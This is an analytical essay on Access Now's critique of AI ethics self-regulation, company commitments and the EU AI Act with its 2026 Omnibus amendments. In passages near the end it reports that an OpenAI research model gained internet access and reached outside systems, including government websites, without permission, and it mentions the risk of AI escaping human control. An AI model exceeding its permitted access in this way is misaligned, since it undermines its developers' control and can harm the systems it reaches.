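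Leufer takes much the same position in AI Myths, but with a different emphasis. In 2019 he treated guidelines as groundwork for law, and in 2020 mainly as a way to avoid it. They can serve both purposes, because legislators can borrow from the same document that a company cites as a reason to delay legislation.

Access Now had its own stake in these arguments. It had a seat on the group, and *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* pointed out that it also receives funding from technology companies. Leufer said the organisation had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for regulation, but was not "an anti-tech lobby".

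### What ethics is good for

Leufer separates ethics as a practice from ethics as a means of governance. He has no complaint when developers improve a product by consulting an ethicist or testing their system with a tool such as IBM's Fairness 360. He objects when an institution relies on guidelines in place of law.

This distinction answers much of what his critics might say. Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, which is on his reading list, warns against dismissing moral philosophy because companies have misused the word "ethics". Bietti sees ethics as a way of reasoning about which policies are right, and people need it to judge laws as well as products. Leufer reasons this way himself when he claims that Clearview's product should not exist. He is open to Bietti's criticism only where he writes that "ethics" lacks teeth when he means that guidelines do.

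Luke Munn went further than Leufer in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, arguing that the principles are meaningless, isolated from how the industry behaves, and toothless. Defenders of guidelines replied that he had picked weak examples. Some guidelines break their principles down into dozens of requirements that a developer can check. A guideline can also require developers to choose a definition of fairness, apply it and publish their choice, so that customers know which definition was used. This is a good answer to Leufer's worry about conflicting readings, which applies best to short lists of principles.

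It doesn't solve the problem of enforcement, and the defenders conceded that guidelines have no force on their own. They pointed to the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that their own products meet EU standards. But the CE mark is backed by law, and authorities can take a falsely marked product off the market. The example shows that self-certification can work under a law, and Leufer has no reason to deny that.

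Medicine also relies partly on ethical principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack what makes those principles effective in medicine: shared aims, duties to the people they serve, tested methods for applying principles, and legal and professional accountability.

### Do companies keep their promises?

Leufer gave examples of companies breaking their principles but no figures. Later researchers have tried to measure how well companies keep their commitments. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point for each item that its own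 public documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scored 80 per cent. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

These scores measure what companies had published by the end of 2024, not what they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise and get no credit for it. Several companies also got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images even though they made no models that produce them. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done if they had made no promises.

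The difficulty of scoring is better evidence for Leufer. Two researchers rated every item separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, often because the wording was ambiguous. For example, the companies had promised "generally" to protect children, and Meta got that point for working with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Only Google and Inflection had documented that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, which fits Leufer's doubts about ethicists inside companies. The same commitment mentioned harmful bias and discrimination in its heading, but not in the sentence setting out what companies would do.

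Twenty companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set risk thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. Eight of them had not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. The commitments were so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. But Stelling and colleagues noted that legislators were starting to write such frameworks into reporting requirements. Hidvégi and Leufer had hoped for something similar in 2019, when they described voluntary guidelines as a first step towards law.

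### Google withdraws a pledge

Google's 2018 list of excluded uses included weapons, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that the company removed both pledges in February 2025. In the current version of its *AI Principles*, Google replaces the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google kept the test that Leufer criticised, whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, almost word for word.

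Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies and like-minded companies should develop AI that supports national security, among other goals. The post does not mention that Google had dropped its pledge on weapons.

Google's removal of the pledge shows that the company could end it without anyone's permission, though the pledge may have restrained Google for more than six years. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same weakness in the safety policies of leading AI companies. These companies define the risks, choose the tests and revise their commitments on their own, and they do not have to justify their safety decisions to any outside forum.

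Binding rules can also disappear. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the US government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, while the voluntary commitments of 2023 stayed in place. But an executive order is unusually easy to cancel, because a new president can do it without a vote in Congress.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) described its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor its most advanced models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports and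 make sure problems get fixed.

An outsider could much more easily check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it "generally" protects children. But the auditors report to the company's board, and the accord has no stated consequences for ignoring it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

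The accord resembles what Ochigame described, a voluntary promise where there might have been a law. According to its text, legislation may eventually make sense. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in the same month. The accord may not have been the reason, since Trump was already resisting new rules. It also didn't prevent legislation in California, which had passed laws earlier that month to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

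### When companies do hold back

Companies sometimes delay their work or withhold a model even when no law requires it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, or how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

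These decisions are evidence against the most cynical reading of Leufer, that companies never put safety before profit, but weaker evidence against his actual claim that the public can't rely on their goodwill. OpenAI paused only after its models had accessed outside systems without permission, including government websites. Leufer had predicted that internal critics would lose arguments over safety, and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

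Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. But the company itself chose how long to delay, and its competitors don't have to follow. When Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, in September, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea without making a similar commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that rivals that spend less on safety can undercut a company that spends more. Slowing down together also carries legal risk. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their coordination broke antitrust law.

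The restraint of 2026 also concerned catastrophic risks, such as AI systems escaping human control, while Leufer wrote about discrimination and surveillance. A developer whose AI model breaks into government computers makes powerful enemies. The victims of a biased or intrusive system usually have less influence. The customer may also be satisfied with the system, as the British police forces were when they lobbied to keep a face recognition program they knew to be biased. A company that gives up such a sale loses money to protect people who are not its customers. Google promised to turn down some surveillance work, but withdrew the pledge in 2025.

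## What does Leufer want instead of self-regulation, and how far has EU law gone that way?

Leufer wants binding law based on human rights. It would ban the most dangerous uses of AI. For every other use, whoever builds or deploys the system would have to show in advance that it respects people's rights. The EU's AI Act is binding and bans some uses of AI, but most of its duties apply only to systems in its high-risk category. Leufer and Access Now had campaigned against limiting duties in this way before the Commission proposed the Act.

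### Why human rights law?

Courts can enforce human rights and have decades of judgments about what those rights mean. A government accused of violating privacy has to answer to a judge who follows earlier cases. Google's AI principles call for weighing benefits against risks, whereas a judge first asks whether a system interferes with anyone's rights, and only then whether the law permits the interference.

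A Dutch case from February 2020 shows how this can work. The government was using a system called SyRI, which combined personal data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Campaigners sued, and a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the government had refused to reveal how SyRI calculated risk. The campaigners did not have to prove that the results were biased, which would have been hard without seeing the model.

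In AI Myths, Jang argues that a legal minimum stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones, which may explain why Google and Microsoft were calling for some regulation by 2020. She and Mueller were still wary of the companies' motives. A legal minimum helps only if it is strict enough, and companies lobby to keep it weak. After Microsoft paused sales of face recognition to American police, the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that the company was still promoting state laws that would let police use the technology.

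Mueller answered the fear that regulation kills innovation with examples such as Ster, a Dutch advertising agency. After the GDPR, Ster began matching adverts to the page instead of the person, and its profits rose. Hand-picked successes can't show how often regulation has that effect. She also argued that a society can reasonably refuse some innovations, and that most people would be happy to lose a race to build "dystopian surveillance tools".

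### Impact assessments and red lines

In *Attention EU regulators* (October 2020), Chander and Jakubowska set out several concrete demands. They worked for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network that includes Access Now, and the post presented both organisations' position. Four months later, Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé (2021) developed the same demands in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*.

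Both posts call for a human rights impact assessment, a documented check of how a system would affect people's rights. Companies and public bodies would need one for every use of AI. The 2021 post adds that the checks should continue while the system is in use. Chander and Jakubowska wanted the results to be public, so that the people affected and the organisations representing them could contest a wrong assessment.

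The assessment would also shift the burden of proof. Usually, people who think a system has violated their rights must show how it harmed them. Chander and Jakubowska gave the example of someone who stays away from a protest because the city uses live face recognition. That person has lost some freedom but could hardly measure the loss. Under their proposal, the developer or the city would have to prove that the system does not violate rights.

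Access Now thought no safeguard would be enough for some uses of AI. By February 2021, it and 61 other organisations had asked the Commission for red lines, most urgently a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé also thought that automated gender "detection" and some forms of behavioural prediction were incompatible with human rights. Access Now later said governments should also prohibit predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crimes or offenders.

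The European Parliament disappointed them in October 2020 by adopting a report on AI ethics that set no red lines and proposed to counter discrimination by "encouraging the de-biasing of datasets". Chander and Jakubowska objected that this implied a technical fix, when marginalised groups needed strict legal requirements. Their criticism applies Leufer's argument about bias to legislation. It also holds for people with more faith in de-biasing, because encouraging it does not oblige anyone to do it.

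The proposal for impact assessments leaves unclear who would write them. Hidvégi and her co-authors wanted independent experts and regulators to assess systems, but also wanted the developer or user to prove compliance through an assessment. If companies write the assessments, they have the same interest in playing down harm that Leufer finds in self-regulation. If independent experts write them, Europe needs enough experts to cover every use of AI. Publishing the assessments makes the first option less worrying, since outsiders could expose a dishonest one, but only if someone reads it.

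### Two ways to regulate the same system

A risk-based approach bases a system's legal duties on its risk category, while a rights-based approach gives people protections that apply whatever the level of risk. Hidvégi and colleagues used automated gender recognition to show why the difference matters. The technology misclassifies trans and gender non-conforming people, though it is often considered trivial. A screen in a shopping centre, for example, might use it to guess the gender of passers-by from their faces and choose adverts to match.

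Under the Commission's 2020 White Paper, a system normally counted as high-risk only if both its sector was risky, as health care is, and the particular use was likely to create significant risks. Retail advertising would probably not be listed as a risky sector, so the screen would not meet the first condition. The Commission also allowed for certain purposes to be treated as high-risk in any sector, including hiring and remote biometric identification, but guessing a person's gender does not identify them. The new duties would therefore not apply to the screen, although existing data protection law still would.

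Under the rights-based proposal, the sector would not matter. The shopping centre would have to publish an assessment of the screen's effects on privacy and equality before switching it on. An organisation representing trans people could challenge the assessment. The shopping centre could not use the screen unless it showed that the screen respected people's rights. Hidvégi, Leufer and Massé would go further and ban this use outright. They did think risk could help decide what should follow from an assessment once it was complete.

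Their model for a rights-based law was the GDPR. It gives people rights over their data and protects those rights by imposing duties on the organisations that use the data. Some of its provisions, such as those on data breaches, depend on risk, but the EU's data protection authorities said during the negotiations that organisations should respect people's rights "regardless of the level of the risks". A rights-based law can still fail in practice, as Chander and Jakubowska acknowledged when they complained that authorities were not systematically enforcing existing data protection rules.

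Leufer and Hidvégi drew the same contrast in their law review article. They argued that moving away from the GDPR's approach undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights. They also expected the problem to spread, because other countries often use EU legislation as a model.

### Is a risk-based law the wrong choice?

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law, took nearly the opposite view. He considers risk-based regulation the right way to control AI without regulating it too heavily, but argues that the AI Act does not follow that approach closely enough. He looked for ways to correct this through guidelines, technical standards and later Commission decisions. In a June 2024 version of the paper, Ebers acknowledged support from CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies, and stated that the research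 was independent.

The case for sorting systems by risk doesn't depend on who paid for the paper. A regulator that has to supervise a spelling checker as closely as a welfare fraud model will have less time for the fraud model. Access Now's proposal also allows some sorting after the assessment, so the practical disagreement is over whether every system should get at least a basic check first. Access Now wanted that check because regulators may miss the harms of a system that has been labelled harmless without one.

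Other scholars doubt that rights and risks are such clear alternatives. De Gregorio and Dunn (2022), in *The European risk-based approaches*, saw the EU's risk rules as a way of balancing fundamental rights against innovation, and counted the GDPR among those rules. Vargas and De Gregorio later observed that EU risk regulation, which traditionally relied on scientific evidence, increasingly rests on constitutional values, including fundamental rights. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues more sceptically that even the rights in the GDPR and the AI Act work in practice as tools for managing risks and balancing interests. If that is right, Leufer's model law is more like the AI Act than he thinks.

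### Can rights be put in a balance?

Hidvégi and colleagues' claim that human rights "cannot be put in a balance with companies' interests" is too strong as a description of European law. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows laws to limit many rights if the limits are necessary and proportionate, and serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. The Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so companies' interests can be considered. Even the judges in the SyRI case weighed the benefits of fighting fraud against the intrusion into private life.

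A narrower version of the claim still holds. European law allows balancing, but it gives good reasons not to leave the balancing to an interested party. Under Article 52, a legislature has to set any limit on a right in law, the limit must leave the essence of the right intact, and courts can strike it down. Access Now feared an approach in which a company would weigh its own business risks against other people's rights and would profit from finding the risk low.

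### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act includes some of the bans that campaigners wanted. Article 5 prohibits certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, as Clearview AI did with online photographs. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The bans on face recognition and predictive policing are much narrower than those Access Now called for. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A national law must permit these uses, and police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act classes face recognition on recorded footage as high-risk, so police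 can use it under conditions. It forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, but generally allows forecasts of where crime will happen. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Act also requires public bodies and some private firms, including the bank in the loan example, to assess the impact of most high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. But it doesn't require them to publish the full assessment or give the people affected a procedure for contesting it. For most high-risk uses, providers check their own compliance with the Act's technical requirements.

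The shopping centre's screen remains legal under the Act. The ban on sorting people by their biometric data covers inferences about race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life and sexual orientation, but not gender. However, the operator must tell passers-by that the system is in use, which the White Paper's proposals would probably not have required.

In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, a September 2024 post listed on Leufer's staff profile, Access Now said that the Act's exceptions "make a mockery" of any claim to protect rights, and that the Act discriminates against migrants and exempts police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. In fact, these authorities must register most of their high-risk systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. That still defeats Access Now's purpose, because people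 outside government can't challenge systems they don't know about.

### The fight over registration

In 2025 the Commission proposed a law to simplify the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would have removed a safeguard against companies that classify their own systems too leniently. A system for a sensitive purpose such as hiring normally counts as high-risk, but under Article 6(3) its provider can avoid the high-risk duties by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The safeguard is Article 49(2), which requires the provider to register such a system in a public database anyway.

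The Commission wanted to delete that duty. In February 2026, an open letter listed on Leufer's Access Now profile urged legislators to keep it, arguing that it stops providers from circumventing the Act's core obligations. The duty matters because a dangerous system might be wrongly classified as low-risk, which was Access Now's first objection to risk-based law.

The registration duty survived in a weaker form. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it no longer requires providers to list the member states where the system is available or to enter a short summary of why they consider it not to be high-risk. Providers must still document their reasoning, and national authorities can request it. The public can therefore see that a company has exempted its system and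 on which of the permitted grounds, but not its explanation.

The Omnibus also lets more companies and public bodies use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission wanted to allow this wherever it was "necessary", but legislators restored the stricter test of "strict necessity". For systems outside the high-risk category, the provision permits bias correction but does not require it, which resembles the encouragement that Chander and Jakubowska criticised in 2020.

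### New bans and later deadlines

The Omnibus also added two red lines, banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans also cover systems not intended for these purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and their providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Legislators justified the bans as proportionate limits on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. A red line can therefore result from balancing rights and depend partly on whether a company has managed a risk properly, although Leufer's side had tended to treat red lines as the opposite of both balancing rights and managing risk.

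Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The main dates for the amended Act are now:

- 2 February 2025: the original prohibitions apply.
- 2 August 2026: most rules outside the high-risk category apply.
- 2 December 2026: the two new prohibitions apply.
- 2 December 2027: the main duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, 16 months later than planned.
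- 2 August 2028: they apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Omnibus sets no separate date for registration under Article 49(2). The duty depends on the high-risk classification rules, so it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

The delay happened because standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for turning the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. They had published one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The delay also exempts more systems, because the high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027, for example, can keep selling that version without meeting them. Systems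 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Critics who think the Act is too strict were also dissatisfied with the Omnibus. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought the EU time.

### Human rights and catastrophic risk

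In its September 2024 post, Access Now also attacked campaigners concerned with AI safety and threats to humanity's survival. It called even the moderate organisations among them "radically utilitarian", meaning that they judge policies by their total consequences, and considered this incompatible with human rights. It complained that "science fiction risks that will never materialize" were drawing regulators' attention away from surveillance and online abuse.

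The word "never" was too strong. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 came after its models had accessed outside systems without permission. This access was far from threatening humanity's survival, but AI acting outside its developers' control is one of the dangers that worry safety groups. The charge of utilitarianism also doesn't apply to everyone who worries about such risks. The European Convention protects the right to life and requires states to guard people against serious known dangers, so people can call for regulation of catastrophic risks on the same legal basis that Leufer uses to oppose surveillance.
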